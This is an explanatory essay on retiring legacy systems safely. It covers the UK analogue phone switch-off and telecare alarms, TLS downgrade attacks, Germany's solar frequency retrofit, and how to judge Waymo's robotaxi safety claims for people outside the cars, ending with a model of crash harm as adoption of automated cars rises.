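In 2017 BT announced that it would retire Britain's analogue telephone network, which then had 16 or 17 million customers, according to Mobile Europe's *Inside Openreach’s final push to shut down the UK’s old telephone network*. Its digital replacement carries calls as data over broadband. Supporting the old network indefinitely was not realistic. Some of its parts are no longer made, and the engineers who understand it are retiring, according to the UK health and technology departments' *Telecare National Action Plan* (DHSC and DSIT, 2025). Other countries will face the same problem, since the EU wants its members' copper networks retired by 2035 (Euronews, *One million UK customers at risk*, 2026).

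Most customers only have to plug their phone into a broadband router instead of the wall. The change is more dangerous for the roughly 2 million people who use telecare, usually a pendant or button that calls a monitoring centre. Most of these alarms have relied on analogue lines.

Many old alarms identify themselves to the monitoring centre with a series of tones. A digital line splits sound into packets of data, and small losses or delays that a listener would hardly notice can garble the tones. The alarm may fail even when the owner's phone works perfectly. DHSC and DSIT found that reliability depends on the model of alarm, the signals it uses, the type of line, the phone company and the monitoring centre's equipment. A successful test in one house is therefore weak evidence that an alarm will work next door.

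Power cuts are the other danger. An analogue line carries electricity from the telephone exchange, so a basic corded phone keeps working during a power cut. A digital line needs a router, which runs on mains power. Old alarms typically have a battery that lasts 12 to 24 hours, but they can't call for help once the router shuts down. If the router has a one-hour battery, a man who falls five hours into a power cut won't be able to reach anyone with his alarm.

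Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, requires phone companies to provide at least an hour of free backup power to customers who depend on a landline to call 999. Alarms call a monitoring centre instead of 999, so the companies have no duty to keep them working. This is hard to defend, because many owners rely on their alarm to call for help.

### Ways to keep an old alarm working

The government wants every user eventually to have a digital alarm that works during a power cut, but it accepts temporary measures. One was BT's Pre-Digital Phone Line, which kept the old wire into the home and its power supply while replacing equipment at the exchange. It didn't work on lines with broadband, and by June 2026 it was closed to new customers, according to ISPreview, a telecoms news site.

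Sheltered housing can use a converter, a box in the building that turns the tones into a digital message before they reach the phone line, which removes the risk of garbling. Another version sounds cheaper and converts the tones at a remote data centre, but they must cross a phone line to get there, so they can still arrive garbled.

Many digital alarms contain a SIM card and use the mobile network, but only some mobile masts have backup power. The mobile companies will also close their 2G networks by the end of 2033, so a council that replaces its alarms with 2G models because of the telephone switch-off will have to replace them again.

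### The incidents of 2023

In November and December 2023 Virgin Media told Ofcom about several serious incidents involving alarm users it had moved to digital lines. Ofcom (2025) found that between August 2022 and December 2023 the company had failed to identify some of its alarm users properly. It had also disconnected known alarm users who did not respond to its messages, which put thousands of people at direct risk. Ofcom fined Virgin Media £23.8 million, reduced from £34 million because the company admitted fault and settled.

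DHSC and DSIT acknowledge a small number of deaths where alarms failed after the switchover, and ISPreview mentions the reported deaths of two vulnerable Virgin Media customers. Ofcom examined Virgin Media's procedures but did not rule on the cause of any death.

Disconnecting people to get their attention was a particularly bad idea. A customer might ignore four letters because she doesn't care about her landline, or because she is in hospital, has dementia or can't read them. The last three reasons are more likely if she has an alarm. Telecompaper's *BT says over 95% of customers have migrated to digital landlines* describes a gentler version that BT later tried on people who had ignored messages for two years, pausing their broadband but keeping the landline on. This is much safer, provided nobody in the house has an alarm that uses the broadband.

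The industry paused forced moves, and in December 2023 the main phone companies signed a charter with the government. They promised not to move a known alarm user until the customer, the phone company or the alarm provider had confirmed that the customer had a compatible, working alarm. BT restarted the moves with lines nobody was using, according to ITPro's *BT just extended the PSTN switch-off deadline*. In May 2024 BT postponed the final date from the end of 2025 to January 2027.

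### The rules for people who don't respond

The companies' current checklist for forced moves, *Telecoms Modernisation* (2026), requires them to begin with a small group of customers who are unlikely to come to harm. They must ask councils for lists of alarm users and run other checks, such as whether a line has ever called an alarm monitoring centre. If a vulnerable customer reports that her phone or alarm has stopped working, the company must prioritise restoring her phone line where it can, which may mean temporarily reconnecting the analogue line.

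Checking call records misses someone who has owned a pendant for six years and never pressed it. If they also bought it privately, they may not be on the council's list.

The companies may eventually cut off a household that doesn't cooperate. Under the *Communication Providers Final Engagement Protocol* (2026), they must first contact the customer three times by at least two methods, including a letter. An ordinary customer then gets at least 30 days' notice. A vulnerable customer gets 60 days, with at least three phone calls to them or someone they have nominated. If the customer uses an alarm, the company must also warn the alarm provider or the council at least ten working days before the 60 days end, if it knows whom to tell and the law allows it to.

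The protocol treats people who refuse to move the same as people who never answer. The notice is probably adequate for a refuser who has heard the warnings and has another way to call for help, though whether it is fair to compel her is a separate question. Silence from an alarm user should lead to a visit. Under the protocol, her alarm provider should make sure she has a working alarm, but nobody has to see her before her line is disconnected. Virgin Media now goes further by continuing to contact alarm users who don't respond instead of disconnecting them, and it is working with councils on what to do when its old network closes.

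Rules also depend on staff following them. In February 2026 Ofcom raised concerns that BT's staff could wrongly record whether a customer had an alarm, and that BT might be slow to restore an alarm user's service after a failed move. *Ofcom secure BT changes to protect vulnerable UK users* (Jackson, 2026) reports that BT agreed to add system alerts, training and checks after each move, with the last changes due by the end of November.

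### The lines still unmoved

About a million lines still used the old network on 30 October 2026, roughly 300,000 of them at business premises (Jackson, 2026, *Openreach warn 1 million analogue UK phone lines*). Regional figures from Openreach, the BT company that runs the lines, add up to about 1.09 million, down from about 2.5 million in late April, a fall of some 53,000 a week. At that pace, nearly 400,000 lines would remain on 31 January 2027, and the pace may well slow because most of the easy moves are done.

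Some of the remaining owners don't know they have an old line. A company that manages a block of flats may have forgotten the one that connects the lift's emergency phone. ISPreview's *Openreach warn 500k UK business lines haven't switched away from legacy phones* (2026) put the number of lift lines still to move at more than 12,000 in February. If one of those lines is switched off before it is moved, a visitor trapped in the lift would find that the emergency phone doesn't work, despite having had no part in the decision.

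Openreach says the deadline won't move again, but it doesn't plan to cut off every household on 1 February. It will transfer leftover lines to a temporary service called Emergency Voice Access, for which phone companies will pay at least £35 a month per line. Jackson (2026) warns in *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off* that business lines won't have the same protection.

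The emergency service was not designed to carry critical alarm or lift signals, according to ISPreview's *Openreach Pilot Emergency UK Phone Lines for 2027 Analogue Switch-Off* (2026). It therefore protects poorly an alarm user whom nobody has identified. She will hear a dialling tone on her phone and reasonably conclude that her pendant works too. Before transferring a line, the phone company should call the house and ask whoever answers to press any alarm they have.

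### Downgrade attacks on encrypted web connections

Old telephone equipment mainly endangers its own users, whereas support for old encryption can endanger people who have already upgraded. When a browser connects securely to a website, the two agree on a version of an encryption protocol called TLS (SSL in its early versions). Old versions have flaws that newer ones lack. *RFC 7507* (Bortzmeyer, 2015) explains that an attacker can try to disrupt this negotiation so that the two sides settle for something weak, which engineers call a downgrade attack.

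Browsers made such attacks easy by being helpful. Some faulty web servers broke off the connection when a browser offered a version they didn't recognise, instead of replying with an older one. To reach those sites, browsers tried again with older versions. But a browser couldn't distinguish a faulty server from an attacker who was interrupting the connection. An attacker on a café's Wi-Fi could therefore

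1. block the browser's attempt to connect with a modern version;
2. block each retry until the browser offered SSL 3.0, which dates from 1996;
3. let that connection through and exploit its flaws.

In October 2014, researchers at Google published an attack of this kind called POODLE. It could steal the cookie that keeps someone logged in to a website, and it needed about 256 requests to recover each character. A 16-character cookie would take about 4,000 requests, which a malicious script could make the victim's browser send. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reported that SSL 3.0 accounted for about 0.3% of the browser's secure connections at the time. Supporting it for those few connections exposed anyone whose browser and bank both still accepted it, even if they normally used a safer protocol.

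The technical standard RFC 7507, *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015), defined a signal to close this gap. A browser adds the signal when it retries a connection with an older version of the protocol. If the server supports a newer version, the first attempt should have worked, so the server refuses the connection. A server that supports only the old version connects as before.

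The signal let people keep using old servers without allowing attackers to push everyone else onto the old version. But like car-to-car radio, it worked only when both sides had it, and it didn't repair the old version for people who depended on it. Sysprogs' *MBEDTLS_SSL_FALLBACK_SCSV*, a copy of the documentation for a widely used encryption library, recommends that software connecting to a server not fall back unless it absolutely must reach a faulty one.

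Retiring the old protocol versions solved the rest of the problem. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, prohibited SSL 3.0 in June 2015. In October 2018 the makers of the four main browsers announced that they would drop the next two versions, TLS 1.0 and 1.1, in early 2020. A later standard, RFC 8996, prohibited both in March 2021 and made Moeller and Langley's signal obsolete. The newest version, TLS 1.3, has its own protection against downgrades.

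Internet engineers had long followed the maxim that software should be strict in what it sends and tolerant in what it accepts. In RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (2023), Martin Thomson and David Schinazi argue that this tolerance lets faults become permanent. If browsers quietly work around a faulty server, its owner never learns of the fault, and every new browser has to copy the workaround. They want engineers to keep maintaining protocols and get faults fixed.

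The obvious objection to refusing to connect is that it punishes the user rather than the server's owner. Someone may need a badly maintained council website to claim a benefit. A visible warning with a date is a reasonable compromise, because it tells the owner about the fault while people can still use the site. The argument for refusing to connect also doesn't apply to people in the street. Cars must still be designed to avoid a child who runs into the road, because there is no equivalent of a software update for her.

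### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

In Germany the dangerous equipment was fairly new and complied with the rules. Continental Europe's electricity grid runs at 50 hertz. The frequency rises when generators supply more power than people are using and falls when they supply less. From the mid-2000s, German rules required small solar installations to disconnect as soon as the frequency passed 50.2 hertz. This was harmless while there were few of them, but by 2011 Germany had more than 10 gigawatts of solar capacity set to disconnect at that frequency.

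Suppose that on a sunny afternoon a fault cuts off a region importing a lot of electricity. The rest of the grid suddenly has too much power, and its frequency climbs to 50.2 hertz. These solar installations then all switch off almost at once. If 10 gigawatts of panels were running at 60% of capacity, the grid would lose 6 gigawatts. Its fast-acting reserve was 3 gigawatts, enough to replace two very large power stations. The surplus would become a shortage, and grid operators might have to cut off customers to prevent a wider blackout.

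Such frequencies were rare but possible. On 4 November 2006 the European grid split into three parts, and the frequency in one of them rose above 51 hertz. The split happened at about ten at night, when solar panels produce nothing.

The solution for new installations was to reduce their output gradually. Above 50.2 hertz, an installation sheds 40% of its power for each further hertz, and it disconnects only at 51.5. At 50.7 hertz the reduction is

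`40% × (50.7 − 50.2) = 20%`

In the example, the panels would shed 1.2 gigawatts instead of 6, which would help to correct the surplus without creating a shortage.

In July 2012, the government issued an ordinance requiring the grid companies to retrofit about 315,000 existing solar systems larger than 10 kilowatts, in stages that began with the largest and ran to the end of 2014. Technicians could often do this by changing the settings or software of the inverter, the device that connects the panels to the grid. Where inverters couldn't gradually reduce their output, technicians set them to different cut-off frequencies so that they wouldn't all switch off together.

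Estimates of the total cost ranged from €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 per system. Electricity customers paid through grid charges and the renewable energy surcharge. This was fair to the owners, who had installed what the rules required, and it removed their main reason to resist.

Exempting the smallest systems was also sensible, because half a million 5-kilowatt rooftop systems would together produce at most 2.5 gigawatts, which is less than the reserve. The grid could cope with some old equipment as long as not too much of it failed at once.

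### How to switch off a legacy system

The owner should start by counting the equipment that remains, including any that people have forgotten. Customer records and checks for lines that still carry traffic are not enough, because a lift phone may be silent for years, so somebody also has to inspect buildings. The total amount of equipment matters as well as the number of users, because 315,000 solar systems that were individually harmless could together disturb a continent's grid.

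Next, the owner has to find the uses on which someone's life depends, and regular tests help with this. Progress Lifeline, an alarm provider, makes automated calls asking people who haven't pressed their buttons recently to try them. In one round that DHSC and DSIT describe, 60% responded, and of those, 77% made a test call and 23% reported a problem. For every 1,000 people called, that is about 460 tests, 140 reported problems and 400 people who did not respond. Some of the problems may have been unrelated to the switchover, but the people who reported them still needed help. Those who did not respond should be visited first.

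The replacement then needs testing under failure conditions, on the same combination of equipment that people will use. For an alarm, this means turning off the electricity, waiting several hours and pressing the button. To be 95% confident that fewer than one call in 100 fails, testers need about 300 successful calls in a row. If five models of alarm, four phone companies and three monitoring centres are in use, there are 60 combinations to test, which takes 18,000 calls, so the calls need to be automated.

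Field trials can find problems that a laboratory misses. Openreach engineers moved more than a thousand alarm users in a pilot before the company launched a national service for them in October 2025 (Openreach, 2025). But even if none of a thousand alarms had failed, the true failure rate could have been as high as 0.3%, or 6,000 people among 2 million, so checks are still necessary after each move.

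Someone also has to pay for the switch, preferably not the people least able to afford it. Openreach doubled the rental on old lines during 2026, according to its *Time for a big switch up as PSTN switch off looms*. Higher charges are a reasonable way to push phone companies, some of which had been slow to act because they were still making good profits on the old lines, but they do little to help a pensioner who can't afford a new alarm. A council or phone company that wants her off the old network should buy the alarm and send someone to fit it.

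Finally, the owner needs to set a switch-off date, because otherwise people put the work off, but should be able to postpone the date if the replacement isn't ready. BT's postponement gave alarm providers 13 more months. Mozilla turned off the old TLS versions in Firefox in March 2020 but soon turned them back on, because some government websites with information about COVID-19 still needed them. It turned them off again that summer.

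Delay is risky when the old system is deteriorating. Suppose faults on the old network would leave 2% of alarm users without protection at some point in a year, and moving everyone today would break 1% of alarms. A three-month delay would leave about 0.5% of users without protection at some point, so it is worthwhile only if the extra time reduces the share of alarms broken by the move to below about 0.5%. The date can also differ between customers. A phone company could close most of an exchange on time and keep open the few lines where an alarm user hasn't answered the door.

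Changing systems quickly also carries risks, as several computer outages in November 2026 suggest. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes organisations rushing to patch flaws found by AI tools. A classified network at the US National Security Agency went down on 17 November during what the agency called routine maintenance. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems had failed to restart after urgent patching of PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Microsoft traced part of its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. The government said it had no sign that the outages were connected.

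Delaying a patch is also unsafe, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs, then look for unpatched machines. It is better to install the patch on a few machines first, check that they restart, and briefly keep the previous version in case they don't. The owner should then remove the previous version, since an attacker can restore it too.

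## Measuring whether non-adopters are safe

A robotaxi company can't send children into the road to see whether its cars stop, so it has to learn much of its effect on other people from ordinary traffic.

### What to count

Evaluators need to count harm to people outside the system separately from harm to its users. Suppose human drivers would injure 90 people in cars and 10 cyclists over a certain distance. If a robotaxi fleet injures 20 people in cars and 20 cyclists over the same distance, total injuries fall by 60% while injuries to cyclists double. Similarly, a hospital that combines results from work done with and without AI may miss a loss of skill among doctors working unaided.

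The count should also include every injury, whoever was at fault. A pedestrian hit while crossing against the light is still injured. Excluding her would also give the company a reason to argue about blame, and researchers rely on crash descriptions that companies write. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model read the descriptions that operators of automated vehicles file with the US government. The points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these from the descriptions.

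### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around five US cities. Waymo estimates that they were in 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a 95% reduction. The count includes crashes that harmed people inside or outside the robotaxi, whoever was at fault.

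That percentage is based on a small number of crashes. The reduction before rounding is 94.8%, so human drivers would have had about 55/0.948 = 58 such crashes, and Waymo had about 3.

Three is few enough for luck to matter. If a fleet's long-run average over this distance is `m` crashes, the chance of seeing exactly `k` of them is

`P(k) = m^k · e^(−m) / k!`

For a count of three crashes, the usual 95% range for the true average runs from 0.6 to 8.8. At 8.8, a fleet would have three or fewer crashes about 2.5% of the time, and at 0.6 it would have three or more about as often. The range is 1% to 15% of the expected 58 crashes, so even if counting error were the only uncertainty, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

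Even 85% would be a large improvement, but the count could be slightly wrong. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports, and if it can't get a report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown". If three unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%. Waymo's March, June and September 2026 releases all imply about three serious crashes, while the expected number rose from 38 to 50 to 58. That is encouraging if the police reports for the latest crashes have arrived.

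Results for a single city can be much weaker than they look. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for the Atlanta area, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have had none about 15% of the time.

Waymo also publishes figures for three groups of people who are outside its cars. They cover crashes with any reported injury, and the ranges allow for counting error only:

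| Group | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Waymo's crash figures are the best evidence that its cars are safer for non-adopters on city streets, but they can't show whether the cars are safer for every kind of pedestrian. If wheelchair users made up 1% of the expected pedestrian crashes, Waymo would expect about one, and two or three could easily be due to chance. For a group that small, the company needs track tests with a wheelchair, because it would take years to record enough crashes to judge from.

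### People in other cars

Waymo gives no separate injury figure for people in other cars, but its airbag figures give some indication of their risk. Crashes in which the robotaxi's own airbag went off were 95% rarer than for human-driven cars, at 0.05 per million miles against 1.06. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off were 82% rarer, at 0.29 against 1.61. Subtracting the first pair of rates from the second gives the rate of crashes in which an airbag went off only in another vehicle. That rate was about 0.24 per million miles for Waymo against 0.55 for human drivers, a reduction of roughly 56%.

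People in other vehicles therefore seem to have benefited less than the 82% suggests. This is partly because rear-end crashes have fallen less than other kinds, and the robotaxi is usually the vehicle in front. Airbag deployment is also only a rough sign of injury.

Empty cars complicate the comparison further. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with no passenger on board. Someone was hurt in 28% of the 167 driverless crashes he compared with human ones, and in 66% of the human crashes. When the driverless car was carrying someone, the injury rate was 44%. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between the 28% and 66% rates.

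Empty seats in Waymo's cars reduce injuries because fewer people are on board to be hurt, but they don't protect a cyclist in front of the car. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen about as much as crashes that injure someone. This is good evidence for collisions between cars but weaker evidence for pedestrians, because hitting one seldom sets off an airbag. The separate pedestrian figures therefore matter more for judging their safety.

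### How Waymo builds its benchmark

To estimate how often human drivers would have crashed, Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage figures for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its robotaxis use, leaving out freeways.

Waymo then weights the human crash rate toward the districts where its cars drive most. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, so their average is 3. If robotaxis do three-quarters of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5. Weighting can raise or lower the benchmark, so Waymo is right to publish the data others need to check the weighting.

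Waymo also corrects for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which the US government estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. It therefore multiplies the recorded number for human drivers by 1/0.68, or 1.47. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes falls from about 1,024 to 696. Waymo had about 183, so the reduction would still be 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no correction for serious injuries, which probably makes the human drivers in the comparison look slightly safer than they are.

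Many amateur comparisons also confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles, so its benchmark counts a collision between two human drivers as two. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of human crashes by total vehicle miles and comparing the result with Waymo's figure makes the robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

### Independent checks and criticisms

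Quartz reports that some critics want more outside evaluations because much of the data comes from Waymo or its research partners. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published one, *Rise of the machines*, in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions themselves and counted only those crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same places and years.

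The results differed a lot between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars crashed 76% less often than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% less often in Los Angeles and 35% less often in San Francisco. In Austin they crashed 4% more often, on a small sample. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but it covers injury crashes and includes more recent driving. The researchers' judgement about whether a reasonable person would report a crash affects the count of minor crashes more than the count of injury crashes. Across all four cities, IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's 82%.

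IIHS had to use mileage that Waymo supplied, because the government doesn't require companies to report it. The other companies don't volunteer theirs, so nobody outside them can calculate how often their cars crash per mile. Aitken Law's *Speeding Toward the Future* quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative as saying that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than a similar trip with a human driver. That now looks too sceptical about injury crashes involving Waymo's cars on city streets, but it is right about the rest of the industry.

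Other critics accept the comparison but think it sets too low a standard. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing. Britain sets a higher standard, that of a careful and competent driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. If, hypothetically, the worst drivers covered 10% of the miles and had half the injury crashes, the other drivers' injury crash rate would be 56% of the average. Waymo's rate would then be 68% lower than theirs, compared with 82% lower than the average.

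Insurance claims answer a related objection, that the benchmark includes old cars with poor brakes. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, counted claims for injury to other people or damage to their property. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars. Claims measure harm to outsiders better than crash totals do, but they depend partly on fault, so they should supplement a count of all injuries rather than replace it.

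Streetsblog also objects that robotaxis spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars. More miles mean more chances to hit someone, so a per-mile rate understates the risk from a service that drives further for each passenger. The effect here is small. If Waymo drove 15% more miles for the same trips, an 82% reduction per mile would still be a 79% reduction per trip.

Company slogans can overstate the safety data. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim that its cars are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver." That is true for serious crashes, where the 94% reduction reported at the time means about 17 times fewer, but not for all injury crashes, where an 82% reduction means between five and six times fewer.

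A running total can also hide a recent rise in crashes. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Its cars have injured a pedestrian about once every 39 million miles, or about once every ten weeks at 4 million miles a week. If an update tripled that rate, the running total after ten weeks would be about 10 crashes against 107 expected, still a 91% reduction. Waymo should therefore also publish figures for each recent period, even though short periods contain few crashes.

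### What crash totals miss

A car can endanger or obstruct people without touching them. In December 2024, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler described stepping into a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco and watching Waymos drive past. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that he recorded more than a dozen in a week. Waymo told him its software tries to predict whether a person will cross.

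Crash figures don't include cars that fail to yield to a pedestrian but don't hit him. Failures to yield can even reduce the number of crashes, because an old man who gives up crossing a street where cars don't stop for him won't be hit there.

Fowler's test is old, and it doesn't show whether human drivers on his street behave any better. A city could find out by sending trained observers to step into the same crosswalks in the same way and record which cars stop. If about 30% of cars fail to yield, 400 crossings in front of robotaxis and 400 in front of human drivers would measure the difference to within about six percentage points. Traffic tickets may eventually help too. Fowler complained that a driverless car in California couldn't get a meaningful ticket, but the state has since changed its rules, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles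 to Be Cited*.

Waiting for an injury is a poor way to find a fault, so a robotaxi company should count how often its cars drive past stopped school buses. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing in front of it. Northeastern Global News' *How safe are self-driving cars really?* (2025) reports that Waymo recalled 3,067 robotaxis in December 2025. Aitken Law says that Waymo issued a recall that year after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. If one such pass in a thousand hit a child, a company's cars could make 20 of them with a 98% chance of hurting nobody.

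Some harm also involves no contact with the robotaxi. Suppose a cyclist swerves around one that has stopped in a bike lane, and a van hits her. Waymo leaves such crashes out of its comparison with human drivers because police records don't list vehicles that made no contact, so the human data omits them too. This keeps the comparison fair, but the cyclist's injury isn't counted. Waymo could publish these crashes separately, along with the number of times its cars blocked a bike lane or an ambulance.

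### The California freeway suspension

On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into a section of US Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. In San Francisco, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets but continued to serve ordinary streets.

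Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. But three entries into a closure without an injury are very weak evidence of how dangerous such entries are. Even if each entry had a 63% chance of hurting someone, all three would end harmlessly about 5% of the time. The true risk is surely far lower, but the DMV could not have learned it from those three entries. The road workers were relying on cars to stay out and had no way to protect themselves from one that entered.

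The suspension doesn't contradict Waymo's 95% figure, because that figure leaves out freeways. Waymo had been offering freeway rides to the public in California for only about a year. A good record on city streets is weak evidence of safety on a freeway where cars travel twice as fast and workers stand behind a row of cones.

It was also the second suspension of the year. Similar incidents in May led to restrictions and corrections, and Waymo began gradually bringing back freeway rides in late July. The DMV said the cars kept entering construction zones despite the changes. A regulator should therefore ask how many closures the cars approached and how many they entered, both before and after a correction. Under the current order, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the DMV lifts the restriction.

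### Drivers who are not average

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so a company can learn from them sooner, including in simulation. Simulation results depend heavily on how the simulated people behave. In *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact*, Bello, Comert and colleagues (2026) simulated a South Carolina road with traffic lights, where automated cars received the timing of the lights by radio and an attacker tried to jam the signal. They repeated the simulation with four kinds of human driver, from cautious ones, who followed 2 seconds behind the car ahead on average, to aggressive ones, who followed 0.81 seconds behind.

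The critical rear-end share, which measures how often drivers came within 1.5 seconds of hitting the vehicle ahead, was 18 times higher with aggressive drivers than with cautious ones. Hard braking was 13 times higher. These differences appeared without any attack and were much larger than the attack's effect.

Some of the 18-fold difference follows from the set-up, since Bello and colleagues gave the aggressive drivers shorter gaps to begin with. They chose the drivers' characteristics themselves, and each run contained only one temperament, while a real street mixes them, so the number is a poor guide to any actual junction. A sounder lesson is that a test against the average driver would pass a car that some real drivers will run into. If an automated car brakes and the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard, she needs a gap of at least one second. A driver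 with a 2-second gap stops safely, as does one halfway between the two temperaments, at 1.4 seconds, but a driver with a 0.81-second gap hits the car.

Under one of the backup plans, automated cars that lost the signal kept driving on their own sensors. The attack then made fairly aggressive human drivers brake hard more often, but the increase was close to zero for cautious drivers. A company that tested only with careful employees would have missed the problem.

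The simulation also shows that a drop in near misses can be a misleading sign of safety. Rear-end conflicts fell during the attack because automated cars that had lost the signal stopped less often at the lights, so the queues cleared. Under the keep-driving plan, those cars ran 68% more red lights. Anyone who counts near misses should also count broken traffic rules.

### A checklist for safety claims

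Anyone judging a claim that a system is safe for non-adopters can ask:

1. **Who was hurt?** Look for separate figures for people outside the system, and for each group of them.
2. **Which harm did the company leave out?** Crashes it blames on others, crashes without contact and whole types of road are common omissions.
3. **How many cases are there?** Ask for the count as well as the percentage. If the count is zero, the long-run average could still be as high as three.
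4. **Who is the comparison?** It should be people driving on the same streets, and preferably sober ones too.
5. **How recent is the evidence?** A total that covers years of old software can hide a bad update.
6. **What happened when nobody was hurt?** Ask about crosswalks, school buses, roadworks and ambulances.
7. **Whom did the company test with?** The tests should include people who tailgate, hesitate, move slowly or break the rules.
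8. **Can an outsider repeat the calculation?** That requires the mileage as well as the crashes.

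## Testing whether safety requires everyone to adopt

Robotaxis could be much safer than human drivers, and roads could become safe without everyone using them. One way to test whether safety requires universal adoption is to plot expected harm against the share of people who have adopted, and look at the end of the curve, where the last few people adopt. A nearly flat curve there means the holdouts add little harm, while a steep one means they add a lot.

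### A model of two-car crashes

Suppose that a fraction `p` of cars are automated and that cars meet at random. The expected harm from crashes between two cars is then

`H(p) = p²·r_AA + 2p(1 − p)·r_AH + (1 − p)²·r_HH`

where

- `r_AA` is the average harm per encounter between two automated cars;
- `r_AH` is the average harm per encounter between an automated car and a human-driven one;
- `r_HH` is the average harm per encounter between two human-driven cars.

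Only the ratios matter, so `r_HH` can be set to 1. Assume that `r_AH` is 0.2 and `r_AA` is 0.05. When half of all cars are automated, the harm is

`0.25 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.36`

An automated car's crash risk, relative to a human driver's, falls from about 0.2 when nearly all other cars have human drivers to about 0.09 at 90% adoption and 0.05 at full adoption. The 0.2 is roughly in line with Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, which Waymo achieved while driving almost entirely among human drivers. The 0.05 is closer to a guess, since automated cars rarely meet each other yet.

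People on both sides of the argument about universal adoption can use this result. An opponent of compulsion can point out that 96% of the possible reduction has already happened by the time nine-tenths of cars are automated. A supporter can reply that human drivers are a tenth of the total at that point but are involved in 53% of the remaining harm. If they all switched, the remaining harm would fall by 42%. (It wouldn't fall by the full 53%, because their cars would still have the occasional crash.)

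Absolute numbers are less misleading than either percentage. In a country where two-car crashes kill 10,000 people a year, automating the first tenth of cars would save about 1,540 lives a year, and automating the last tenth would save about 365. The last tenth would therefore save about a quarter as many lives as the first, but 365 a year is still a lot.

Refusers also become safer as other people adopt. A human driver's risk per encounter is `p·r_AH + (1 − p)·r_HH`, which falls from 1 at zero adoption to 0.28 at 90% adoption. That is still more than four times the 0.065 risk in an automated car.

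### What changes if the rates change

The most important rate is the one for mixed encounters. The table keeps the other two rates at 0.05 and 1:

| `r_AH` | Harm at 10% adoption | At 50% | At 90% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 1.2 | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

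If an automated car is as safe with a human driver as with another automated car, the last adopters add almost nothing. If it is safe only with other automated cars, half of all drivers have to adopt before the country gets a quarter of the benefit. In the bottom row, early adoption makes the roads slightly more dangerous, which could happen if human drivers often hit automated cars that braked unexpectedly. Near full adoption, the slope of the curve is `2(r_AH − r_AA)`, so the argument about holdouts depends on how much safer an automated car is when the other car is automated too.

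The model leaves out pedestrians, who gain more than robotaxi passengers do when the last drivers switch. A collision with a pedestrian involves only one car, so the harm to pedestrians falls linearly as cars become automated. If automated cars injure a tenth as many pedestrians as human-driven cars do, each extra tenth of adoption removes 9% of the original harm, including the last tenth.

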